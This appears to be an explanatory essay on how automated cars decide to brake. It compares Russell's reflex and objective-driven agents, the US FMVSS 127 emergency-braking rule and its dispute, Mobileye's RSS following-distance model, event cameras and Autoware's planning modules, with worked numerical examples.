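Russell lists emergency braking, together with tic-tac-toe, among the few tasks simple enough for a good hand-written reflex. Even for these tasks, he objects that the reflex cannot change when its policy stops being appropriate. The case for giving the agent an objective is therefore weakest for a car that only has to stop in its lane on a dry road, and gets stronger with each circumstance that might change which action is right.

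### Does everything maximise something?

An obvious objection is that the distinction between having an objective and merely behaving well is only a way of talking. Russell and Norvig themselves say that any rational agent can be described as possessing a utility function. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences (for instance, one that prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C) acts as though it were maximising expected utility. More simply, any rule can be described as maximising utility if we assign a utility of 1 to doing what the rule dictates and 0 to everything else. Under that assignment, the 30-metre rule maximises utility even when the car runs into the obstacle in the rain.

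An engineer can't use a utility function inferred from behaviour to correct that behaviour, because the function changes only when the behaviour does. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* favours explicit goals because they make an agent easier to change. It doesn't claim that good behaviour requires them, and it gives the example of a simple vacuum-cleaning program that acts rationally without containing its utility function.

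That suggests testing whether a system represents its objective by changing only the objective and seeing whether the behaviour changes without retraining or new rules. ReD passes because raising its penalty for hard braking changes how it ranks its next set of plans. The 30-metre rule has no penalty to raise, so it fails. An engineer could replace 30 with 55, but that number describes when to act, and someone outside the car still has to work out which value serves the purpose.

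The test is most useful for learned systems. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Russell said in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, that two popular kinds of agent trained this way have no representation of the objective. One kind uses policy search, which adjusts the policy π directly until the rewards improve. The other uses Q-learning, which estimates Q(s,a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and then picks the action with the highest estimate.

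Q-learning is hard to classify because comparing actions by expected reward resembles having an objective. *Artificial Intelligence* even counts some agents that learn the best action without a model of the world as utility-based. But Russell was right about Q-learning if the test is whether changing the objective changes the car's behavior without retraining. Suppose engineers decide after training that a needless hard stop should carry ten times the penalty. The stored values combine collisions, delays and discomfort into a single total for each action. Those totals stay the same, so the car drives as before until it trains again.

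Some networks would partly pass this test. A driving model that receives the route as an input will head for a new destination at once, as the goal-based taxi does, but it may have no input for how bad a collision is compared with a hard stop. The test therefore has to be applied to each item in the objective. A policy of the form a = π(o, w) that receives the weighting w as an input, and was trained on many different weightings, could pass on every item without predicting any outcomes. An explicit objective and lookahead usually occur together, but they are distinct properties, and Russell's argument is easier to assess when they are considered separately.

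### The price of thinking

An emergency leaves little time for lookahead. Russell and Subramanian offered an answer in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, in the same year as the textbook. They first reject perfect rationality, under which an agent takes the best action at every instant, because choosing an action takes computing time. Much AI research instead aimed at programs that eventually return what would have been the best action when they started. A chess program like this may find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Similarly, a car's program might work out the perfect swerve only after the impact. Having the program first optimise how long to think does not help much, because that calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original one.

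Their proposal, bounded optimality, shifts the question from the best action to the best program:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L_M

L_M is the set of programs that computer M can run, and V measures how well program l performs on that computer in environment E. Performance depends on what happens in the world, so every tenth of a second spent computing counts against the program.

This answers the objection but somewhat weakens the original argument. If a reflex program scores best on the available computer, then the bounded-optimal car is a reflex car, and the objective stays with the designer who chose the program. Russell and Subramanian accept this possibility when they say that their definition makes room for researchers who think systems can do the right thing without planning or reasoning. Whether a car should look ahead is therefore an empirical question.

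In the Autoware measurements, planning took 119 milliseconds on average, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels about 2.4 metres. In the rain example, the fixed rule started braking 20 metres too late. On these averages, saving time is a poor reason to give up lookahead. This comparison does not hold for the slowest one per cent of cases, in which the car travels over 20 metres at that speed during the total delay, whichever stage causes it.

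A car can also react immediately and keep deliberating. Russell and Subramanian mention algorithms that have an answer ready early and improve it for as long as time allows. The car could start braking when a simple condition is met, then spend the next few tenths of a second comparing swerves. But hard braking uses tyre grip that a swerve would need.

### Go without lookahead

Russell doubted in 2019 that policies learned from recordings of human drivers, or by reinforcement learning, would reach the level of safety that driving requires. Results from the board game Go challenge the view that lookahead is indispensable. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested the neural network inside its program AlphaGo Zero with the search switched off, so that it chose each move directly from the position. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier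 AlphaGo that beat the professional player Fan Hui using search.

Search still mattered a great deal. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 2,130 points lower without it. By the Elo formula, the weaker version would win about one game in 200,000 against the stronger. The network had also learned by imitating the results of its own searches, so much of the looking ahead was done in training. The network resembles the steering constant k, except that a computer did the mathematics instead of an engineer. But driving conditions, unlike the rules of Go, can change, and a rain shower can halve a road's grip.

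This last difference supports Russell's argument less than it seems to, because a driving network trained on enough wet roads can learn to brake earlier when the camera shows rain, without any model of friction. The two sides disagree about how many of the circumstances that change the right action can be covered by training. Russell thought that training could not cover enough of them, and as late as 2022 he expected the field to swing back from end-to-end learning. The rarity of emergencies supports his view, since a training set is most likely to lack unusual combinations of circumstances. But a planner's model has gaps too, and lookahead generalises only as far as the model's predictions remain true.

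### An objective that may be wrong

Putting an objective into the car creates a problem that reflexes have in a milder form. A planner pursues its objective, mistakes included, and any harm left out counts as zero. If the designer in the plastic-bag example leaves out the harm a hard stop can do, the braking threshold falls from 0.5% to zero, and the car stops for anything with the slightest chance of being a person. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports similar behavior in San Francisco. The robotics researcher Dorsa Sadigh described getting stuck behind self-driving cars that had stalled for objects such as a bag blowing in the wind. According to the article, any list of the goals and preferences a robotic car should balance ends up incomplete.

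In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls it a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed objective when it may well differ from what people want. He argues that machines should instead pursue people's preferences, treat them as partly unknown, and learn about them from what people do. He formalises this as an assistance game in which a robot must maximise a reward function that only the person knows. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible reward functions and updates them as the two interact. *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a taxi that sounds its horn continuously so that pedestrians know it is coming. The pedestrians cover their ears, swear and perhaps cut the wires, and the taxi can use this as evidence that people dislike the noise.

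Uncertainty also gives a machine a reason to accept human control. Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped in front of something it can't identify, and estimates that people are equally likely to value its driving on at +10 or −30. Driving on is worth −10 on average, and staying put is worth 0. Asking a person who knows the right value is worth +5 on average, because the taxi drives on in the good case, worth +10, and stays put in the bad case, worth 0. In general, if an action has uncertain value U, letting someone veto it is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average value of acting without asking or the value of doing nothing. This assumes that the person judges correctly and that asking has no drawbacks.

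A car travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead must begin to brake within 0.8 seconds, which is too soon for a passenger or remote operator to answer a question. The car can't wait and see either, because it would keep moving toward the pedestrian. Russell notes that when nobody can resolve the uncertainty about objectives, it averages out, leaving an equivalent problem with one definite objective. If the penalty for a hard stop is equally likely to be 5 or 50, the average is 27.5, and the car brakes whenever the chance that a person is ahead exceeds 2.75%. In that short time, it behaves exactly like a car whose designer had fixed the penalty at 27.5.

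The essay adds that this averaging is invalid wherever more evidence about people's preferences can still arrive. For a car, such evidence comes between emergencies, from passengers who complain about hard stops and pedestrians who step back from the kerb. Uncertainty about the objective can therefore improve the numbers a car uses in an emergency, but it does little once the emergency has begun. It also can't supply a consideration that every candidate objective ignores, such as the driver behind, because the average will ignore it too.

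### Choices made beforehand

A driver who swerves to avoid a child has no time to consider the cyclist in the next lane, but an engineer has months to decide how a car should respond. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that this extra time makes programmers more responsible for a bad outcome than a driver, whose split-second, instinctive mistake we may forgive. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), add that many people make this choice together, planning for uncertain risks. They criticise the popular comparison with the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram, partly because it sets aside questions of legal and moral responsibility.

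Russell's account of reflex agents suggests that a car's behaviour is more premeditated when it follows a reflex rule than when it has a written objective. He writes that because reflex agents can't really make decisions for themselves, someone else has to "decide everything in advance". Both kinds of designer deliberate, but the designer of the 30-metre rule fixed the action itself, while the designer of a utility function fixed only how to compare outcomes and left the car to work out the action from what it encounters on the road.

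Writing the objective down also lets other people read it. ReD's penalty for leaving the road, for instance, is higher than its penalty for a collision at 10 m/s. A vehicle whose planner used the same penalties would, other things being equal, accept the collision, and a court could ask its developer to defend the ranking. A trained network may have the same ranking with no line of code that states it. That would make its developer's testimony easier, but the developer would still have chosen, well before the crash, a design in which nobody can find the ranking.

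## Fixed braking rules: automatic emergency braking and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Most new cars already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), a rule much like the 30-metre one but with a better trigger. It acts when the car is about to hit something. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is meant to keep an automated car far enough from others that it never gets that close to a collision. Both are reflexes in Russell's sense, because engineers worked out the consequences of braking beforehand and the car only has to check a condition.

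### When an emergency brake acts

The simplest trigger compares the time to collision with a fixed threshold, but one threshold suits only one speed. For a car at speed v with a maximum deceleration a, dividing the braking distance by the speed gives the time to collision at the last moment when braking can still prevent an impact with a stationary obstacle:

TTC_last = v/(2a)

A car braking at 7 m/s² can stop before hitting a stationary obstacle only if it starts braking when the time to collision is at least 0.99 seconds at 50 km/h, or 1.98 seconds at 100 km/h. A one-second threshold is therefore just enough at 50 km/h but about a second too late at 100 km/h.

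A better trigger is the deceleration the car would need to avoid the impact:

a_req = v²/(2d)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed at which the gap is closing. At 50 km/h, stopping before a stationary car 25 metres ahead requires a deceleration of 3.9 m/s². This rises to 6.4 m/s² at 15 metres and 8.0 m/s² at 12 metres, which is more than the brakes in this example can deliver. The threshold must be somewhat below the brakes' maximum deceleration because the car keeps moving while they build up force. If the car ahead is also braking, the calculation must include its deceleration.

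NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the US regulation of May 2024, describes three functions that work together. A warning prompts the driver to act, automatic braking takes over if the driver does nothing, and brake support adds force if the driver presses the pedal too gently. Manufacturers often divide automatic braking into a partial and a full stage.

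Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 50 km/h. Its system warns the driver at a time to collision of 2.5 seconds, brakes at 4 m/s² from 1.6 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² from 1 second. The warning sounds at 35 metres. Partial braking starts at 22 metres, which is slightly too late to prevent a collision by itself. By the time full braking starts, the car has slowed to about 34 km/h with 9.5 metres left, and it stops almost four metres short of the stationary car. Without the partial stage it would stop less than two metres short. Partial braking adds this margin with little downside, since a false alarm at that stage causes only moderate braking.

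Designers still set the thresholds late, mainly because the driver may be about to steer. A two-metre swerve takes about 0.76 seconds at any speed, but braking must start earlier as speed rises. The last moments for braking and swerving are close together at 50 km/h and more than a second apart at 100 km/h. During that second, a driver who means to overtake can still do so, even though braking alone would no longer prevent a collision. A system that braked any earlier would interrupt many ordinary overtaking manoeuvres. Pedestrians pose a similar problem, since most people who walk briskly towards the kerb stop when they reach it. Waiting lets the system detect whether they stop, but it also means the car only slows before some collisions it could have avoided. Manufacturers can accept this more easily when a driver remains responsible for the car.

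### What the US rule requires

Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to make low-speed AEB standard, and about 90% of the light vehicles built for the US market in 2022 had some form of it. But NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h. It created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which applies to cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million, mostly for software.

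The standard sets a result and leaves the trigger to the manufacturer. In every test run, the car must stop or slow down without touching the target. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the text in the online federal code, lists these tests:

| Target | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 with driver braking | Day |
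| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 with driver braking | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without driver braking | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
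| Adult walking ahead of the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

In the tests with driver braking, the pedal is pressed about one second after the warning, hard enough to produce 0.4 g, and the system must supply the remaining braking. The night tests are run in almost complete darkness, once with low beams and once with high beams. NHTSA considered them important because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Above the tested speeds, the system must still brake at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians, but it does not have to avoid contact.

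Two further tests check for false activations. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes in roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. These tests rule out the crudest systems, such as one that brakes at any strong radar echo, but they cover only two of the many harmless scenes a car meets.

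All the tests take place on dry pavement with a friction coefficient of 1.02, never in rain or fog. A car with a trigger tuned for dry asphalt, like the 30-metre rule, could therefore pass and still hit the obstacle on a wet road.

### The dispute over braking earlier

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for most large carmakers, Toyota and Volkswagen all asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. They doubted that whole fleets could meet the no-contact requirement. The Alliance pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 tests avoided contact at least once in every scenario, and that it failed some runs. In its November 2024 reply, NHTSA cited the same result as evidence that the requirement was practicable. The vehicle cost less than the market average, its manufacturer had not designed it for the standard, and its only contacts were at about 5 km/h or less, in three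 of five runs behind a braking car. NHTSA also cited 70 km/h tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, in which the share of cars that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

The carmakers also argued that the standard would cause false activations. A car that must stop from higher speeds has to brake earlier, when it has less information. Toyota said engineers can design a system to allow for curves and parked cars, but not to predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen added that pedestrians often change course to avoid being hit, so an early stop may be unnecessary.

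The test with the child behind parked cars leaves the least time to respond. In one version, the Alliance's simulations showed that a car would have to respond within 0.35 seconds, and the Alliance warned that a human driver following behind could not match that. A rough calculation allows about 0.8 seconds for detection and brake build-up. The child comes into view about 2.2 metres from the middle of the car's path and takes 1.6 seconds to get there. At 50 km/h the car covers 22 metres in that time, and it needs about 11 metres to stop at 9 m/s². Partial views, slower brakes and unfavourable test tolerances would all shorten the time available. NHTSA has since corrected the test, which was harsher on very narrow cars than the agency intended.

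NHTSA replied that nobody had shown that false activations in general would increase, but conceded that it had too little data to say how often they happen. It assumed that the rate would stay the same, and argued that benefits 17 to 21 times the costs left plenty of room for error. It would handle individual defects through recalls. This is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty about the overall rate, but it means that drivers discover on public roads which situations wrongly trigger the brakes.

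Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and one death among pedestrians each year. The change would also barely delay braking. A car braking at 7 m/s² takes about 0.55 metres to shed its last 10 km/h, so from 50 km/h it would need to start braking only 0.04 seconds earlier to avoid contact altogether. The high test speeds do far more than the no-contact rule to make cars brake earlier. The carmakers would mainly have gained a margin for error, which is small compared with the variation of at least 0.15 seconds that the Alliance itself cited in tested cars' braking start times.

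The Alliance went to court on 17 January 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the new administration reviews the standard. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as a decision. The release says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that cars from the 2025 model year still struggled at high speed and in low light. It also asks for the data on false activations that NHTSA lacked in 2024. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's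 *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and says it is puzzling that the same department is speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

### Crashes prevented and needless stops

The largest study of AEB comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA's. According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), the researchers matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. Automotive Dive reports that the analysis used about 2.1 million of these crashes and found a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes across 168 models from 2015 to 2023. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver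 Assistance* shows the reduction rising from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents a much smaller share of crashes with people outside cars than of rear-end crashes. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 9%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had earlier estimated a 25 to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, and part of the difference may be due to the wider mix of road users in the newer study. Even the earlier estimate is only about half the reduction in rear-end crashes. A car ahead is large, reflects radar well and usually stays in its lane, so a closing gap nearly always means danger. Pedestrians may be hidden or in the dark, and their movements are harder to predict because they can stop within a step.

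No comparable study exists for needless braking. The Hyundai recall was based on fewer than one report per thousand vehicles, but many owners never report a false stop that ends harmlessly. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* mentions an investigation into Freightliner trucks that has been open since May 2023 and began with 18 complaints, some about trucks that stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have told regulators that their brakes reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a bend. Such reports help identify what triggers false braking, but they can't establish how often a typical car brakes needlessly, because nobody records how many kilometres cars travel without a false stop.

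### The following distance in RSS

AEB responds only once a gap is closing. If two cars travel at 72 km/h with five metres between them, the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, so neither trigger fires. Yet the second car will almost certainly hit the first if the first brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed RSS partly to rule out such situations. Their minimum gap assumes that the car in front does the worst that its driver could reasonably do:

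d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at speed v_f. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a_acc. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

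In an example with two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 5 m/s². During the response time, it covers 10 metres at its original speed plus 0.25 metres from accelerating. It then travels 44.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

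A similar calculation gives a minimum sideways distance. RSS calls a situation dangerous when two vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes, for example, are too close lengthwise, but their sideways distance keeps them safe. The "proper response" to a dangerous situation depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the gap to the car ahead has become too short, the rear car must start braking within the response time, at b_min or harder, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car may not brake harder than b_max. If two cars side by side have drifted too close, both must stop moving towards each other. RSS also has rules for right of way and for places where parked cars or buildings block the view.

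### What the guarantee covers

If every car always makes the proper response, no two cars collide. The proof shows that if the gap is safe at one moment, the rear car can still stop behind the front car whatever the front car does within its limits, and the proper response preserves that ability at the next moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for cars following one another, using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The paper also translated the model into Python code that can run in a simulator, using a method that carries the proof over to the code.

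When only one car follows the rules, the model guarantees only that this car will not cause a collision. Other cars may still hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no stronger guarantee is possible, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape if a neighbour swerves into it. The model therefore defines responsibility as well as distances.

The proof also assumes that every speed and distance is correct. If the sensors miss the car ahead, the software cannot check the gap against the minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose a majority vote among three subsystems built on different sensors. If each fails with a small probability p and the failures are independent, two or more fail together with a probability of about 3p². For p = 1 in 10,000, that is 3 in 100 million. But heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar together, which makes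 the true probability much higher.

RSS also relies on other road users staying within the limits it assumes. Suppose the front car in the example hits an overturned lorry and stops within a metre, far more abruptly than it could by braking. The car 29 metres behind keeps its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², harder than RSS demands. Although it has followed the rules, it still hits the wreck at about 30 km/h.

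### Choosing the numbers

RSS fixes the form of the rule but not its parameter values. Three illustrative sets of values show how much the results at 72 km/h depend on them. The last column assumes a lane full of five-metre cars, all keeping exactly the minimum gap.

| Setting | ρ | a_acc | b_min | b_max | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 13 m | 4,000 |
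| Middle | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 29 m | 2,100 |
| Conservative | 1 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 65 m | 1,000 |

The conservative setting halves lane capacity compared with the middle one. Its 65-metre gap is also hard to keep in dense traffic, because other drivers move into it and the automated car has to drop back each time. Merging is even harder. If the same minimum applies to the car behind, the automated car needs an opening of about 135 metres, which may take a very long time to appear at rush hour.

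With the lax setting, the car merges easily into an opening of about 31 metres, but its safety guarantee holds only if nobody brakes harder than 7 m/s². If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² on good asphalt, the guarantee no longer applies, and the rear car can hit the front car with a speed difference of more than 30 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They require a safety model to be useful as well as sound, so it must permit reasonably agile driving. They want regulators to set the numbers, with different values for wet or icy roads. Automated cars could also have a shorter response time and a higher b_min than human drivers, because they react faster and brake harder. This would shorten the required following distance without weakening the safety proof.

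These replies help, but someone must still decide how unlikely a hard stop must be before the rule may ignore it, and the proof doesn't help with that decision. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts. A regulator who sets b_max is weighing collisions against traffic flow, and the car receives only the resulting number.

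### Faster sensing with event cameras

Engineers can also improve a reflex by giving it earlier information. An ordinary camera that takes 20 images a second can miss a pedestrian for up to 50 milliseconds, the gap between images. In an event camera, each pixel independently reports a change in brightness as soon as it happens. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) puts the delay at under a millisecond. It also reports that event cameras capture a brightness range of more than 120 decibels, compared with 60 to 70 for a typical camera, which helps with headlight glare and tunnel exits.

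An event camera outputs a stream of separate changes rather than a picture, so standard image-recognition networks handle its output poorly. *Hierarchical Neural Memory Network for Low Latency Event Processing* (2023) presents a network designed for such streams that cut latency by 40 to 50% compared with earlier methods. In *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (2024), Gehrig and Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary one taking 20 images a second, and a network updated its detections between images from the events alone. The system detected objects as quickly as a camera taking 5,000 images a second would, while producing only as much data as one taking 45. Later work such as *Self-Supervised Event Representations* (2025) aims to run this kind of perception in real time on small reprogrammable chips. The results above concern detection, and the review *Hardware,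 Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor* (2025) still describes collision avoidance as something that could benefit from event cameras.

At 50 km/h, a car travels only 0.7 metres in the 50 milliseconds an event camera saves, and the Autoware vehicle took ten times as long to get from sensor data to a plan. But a braking car loses its last 11 km/h within 0.7 metres, so the saving can determine whether it hits a pedestrian. Event cameras still don't help with Volkswagen's objection, because seeing a pedestrian's first step 50 milliseconds sooner doesn't tell the car whether the pedestrian will take a second.

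### What the designer has to foresee

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of rear-end crashes, although it has no representation of injury or of why injury should be avoided. It works because braking is nearly always the right response when a car is about to hit the one ahead. People have had to write exceptions for the situations where it isn't. FMVSS 127 lets manufacturers have AEB switch off when the driver selects tow mode or the low gear range of a four-wheel drive, and it allows an off switch in police cars. AEB need not work below 10 km/h, partly because drivers manoeuvre close to walls in garages and some vehicles have to push things. Designers would also need to anticipate exceptions for an automated car with its own planner, because a separate AEB system may interfere with a swerve. Uber disabled Volvo's system while Uber's own computer was driving.

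RSS adapts better to changing conditions because its formula preserves some of the reasoning behind it. If rain halves both braking values in the middle setting, the minimum gap grows from 29 to 48 metres without a new rule. But RSS has no measure of how bad an outcome is, so an engineer who decided that hitting a cyclist is worse than hitting a van could only account for that by adjusting the distances.

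The formula helps least when the gap is already far too short, for instance because another driver has cut in eight metres ahead and braked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' RSS also has a rule for this case, which requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The car can't determine whether this is possible from a minimum distance, so applying this fixed rule requires a planner that predicts where each possible manoeuvre would lead.

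## From detected object to manoeuvre: the open-source system Autoware

A planner can compare manoeuvres only with the information it gets from perception. Commercial developers rarely publish the details of what perception passes to the planner, but the documentation for Autoware, the open-source system whose delays He and Shi measured, describes it field by field. According to Autoware Foundation's *News*, version 2.0 came out on 2 November 2026. The manuals for several of its braking modules predate that release, so some of the settings they list may have changed.

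Developers adapt Autoware to their own vehicles, and its default settings are a starting point. Those settings are weak evidence of how robotaxi companies tune their own software. The Autoware Foundation's *Planning component design* says that guaranteeing absolute safety is not one of its goals.

### What the planner receives

Suppose again that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Autoware Foundation's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes how version 2.0.0 processes the laser pulses that return from the pedestrian's body. A neural network called CenterPoint covers a square extending 76.8 metres from the car on each side and divides it into cells 0.32 metres wide, so a pedestrian fills only a few cells. It scores every possible object and discards those below 0.35. A clustering program also groups neighbouring laser points into objects, without classifying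 them. The tracker publishes its results ten times a second, and a prediction program uses the map to predict where each tracked object will go.

The planner receives the pedestrian as one entry in a list of objects. Autoware Foundation's *Perception* specifies these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | A number for the object |
| Existence probability | How likely it is that the object is real |
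| Classification | One or more labels, such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle", each with a probability |
| Position, velocity, acceleration | A best estimate of each, with a covariance that expresses its uncertainty |
| Predicted paths | One or more series of future positions, each series with a single confidence value |
| Shape | A box, cylinder or polygon, with its dimensions |

This format can represent uncertainty about an object's present state in detail. An entry can describe something that is 70% likely to be a pedestrian and 30% likely to be a cyclist, with a position accurate to about 20 centimetres. The format represents uncertainty about the future less fully, because the positions along a predicted path have no covariance of their own. It also has no field for where a pedestrian is looking or whether they are leaning forward to run, even if a camera has captured both.

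The planner also gets all the laser points that did not come from the ground, and a grid that marks the areas the sensors cannot see. Autoware Foundation's *Planning* notes that the points come without shape or velocity.

### Which module stops the car

Autoware's default planner consists of modules for particular situations. At a pedestrian crossing, the car follows a timing rule from Autoware Foundation's *Crosswalk*. Let t_car and t_ped be the times the car and the pedestrian need to reach the point where their paths meet. With the manual's example settings, the car drives on if

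t_car + 4 s < t_ped or t_ped + 13 s < t_car

and otherwise plans a stop. Take a car that is 3 seconds from that point and a pedestrian who is 11.2 metres from it. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s the pedestrian needs 8 seconds, so the car drives on. If the tracker puts the speed at 1.7 m/s, the pedestrian needs only 6.6 seconds and the car plans a stop. The module also assumes that the car keeps its present speed, because the rest of the planner has not yet worked out the actual speed.

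Away from a crossing, two other modules can stop the car. According to Autoware Foundation's *autoware motion velocity run out module*, Run Out calculates when the car and the pedestrian would be in each other's paths and uses those times to decide whether to stop. Obstacle Stop places a stopping point in front of objects near the planned path. The car is unlikely to steer around the pedestrian, because the module described in Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for static objects* plans a way around stationary objects, and its counterpart for moving objects is off by default. Occlusion Spot, which would slow the car beside the van before anyone appeared, is also off by default.

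These modules predict what will happen if the car carries on, then apply a rule. They don't compare braking with swerving, so in Russell's terms they are closer to reflexes than to lookahead. Version 2.0 introduces a design that makes this comparison possible, in which one program generates candidate trajectories and another selects among them.

The planner outputs a trajectory, usually ten seconds long, with a target position, speed and acceleration for every tenth of a second. Autoware Foundation's *Control component design* describes how separate controllers turn the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration. A gate selects between these commands, those of a human operator and those of an emergency manoeuvre. Finally, an adapter looks up how far to press that particular vehicle's brake pedal to get the requested deceleration.

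### When a planned stop comes too late

Obstacle Stop drops its planned stop if the car would have to brake harder than a set limit. According to the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*, the module is not meant for sudden emergency braking. The crossing module has an optional setting that also drops a planned stop if it would require braking beyond a set limit.

Autoware leaves such cases to a separate emergency brake, which is on by default in Autoware Foundation's *Control launch files*. It can work directly from laser points, without an object label. It ignores clusters of fewer than ten points or lower than 10 centimetres, and checks the rest against the car's predicted path. Autoware Foundation's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* gives a trigger distance adapted from RSS. For a stationary obstacle, this is the ordinary stopping distance plus two metres.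 With the default response time of 1 second and deceleration of 3 m/s², it comes to 48 metres at 50 km/h. But the default predicted path extends only 1.5 seconds ahead, or about 21 metres, so the module cannot react to an obstacle until the car is far inside the trigger distance. *Test Results of the Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB) Module in Real Life* reports that in a test at only 10 km/h, the car hit the obstacle because the predicted paths were too short.

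The default deceleration for an emergency stop in that test was 2.5 m/s². If the pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h and the car starts braking half a second later, it has 18 metres left and, at that deceleration, hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h. Developers can lengthen the path and set harder braking, but according to the manual this may also cause more unnecessary activations.

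### A small probability and the planner's cost function

Engineers often write a lookahead planner's objective as a cost function, which gives worse outcomes a higher number. A simple one is

J = C·P(collision) + D

C is the penalty for a collision, and D covers discomfort, delay and the risk of being hit from behind. The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest J.

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb steps out with probability p, and a car that continues at 50 km/h hits them in 80% of those cases. Let C be 1,000, and let D be 20 for a hard stop, which prevents the collision. The expected penalty is then 800p for continuing and 20 for braking. The car drives on if p is 2%, when continuing has a penalty of 16, but brakes if p is 3%, when that penalty rises to 24.

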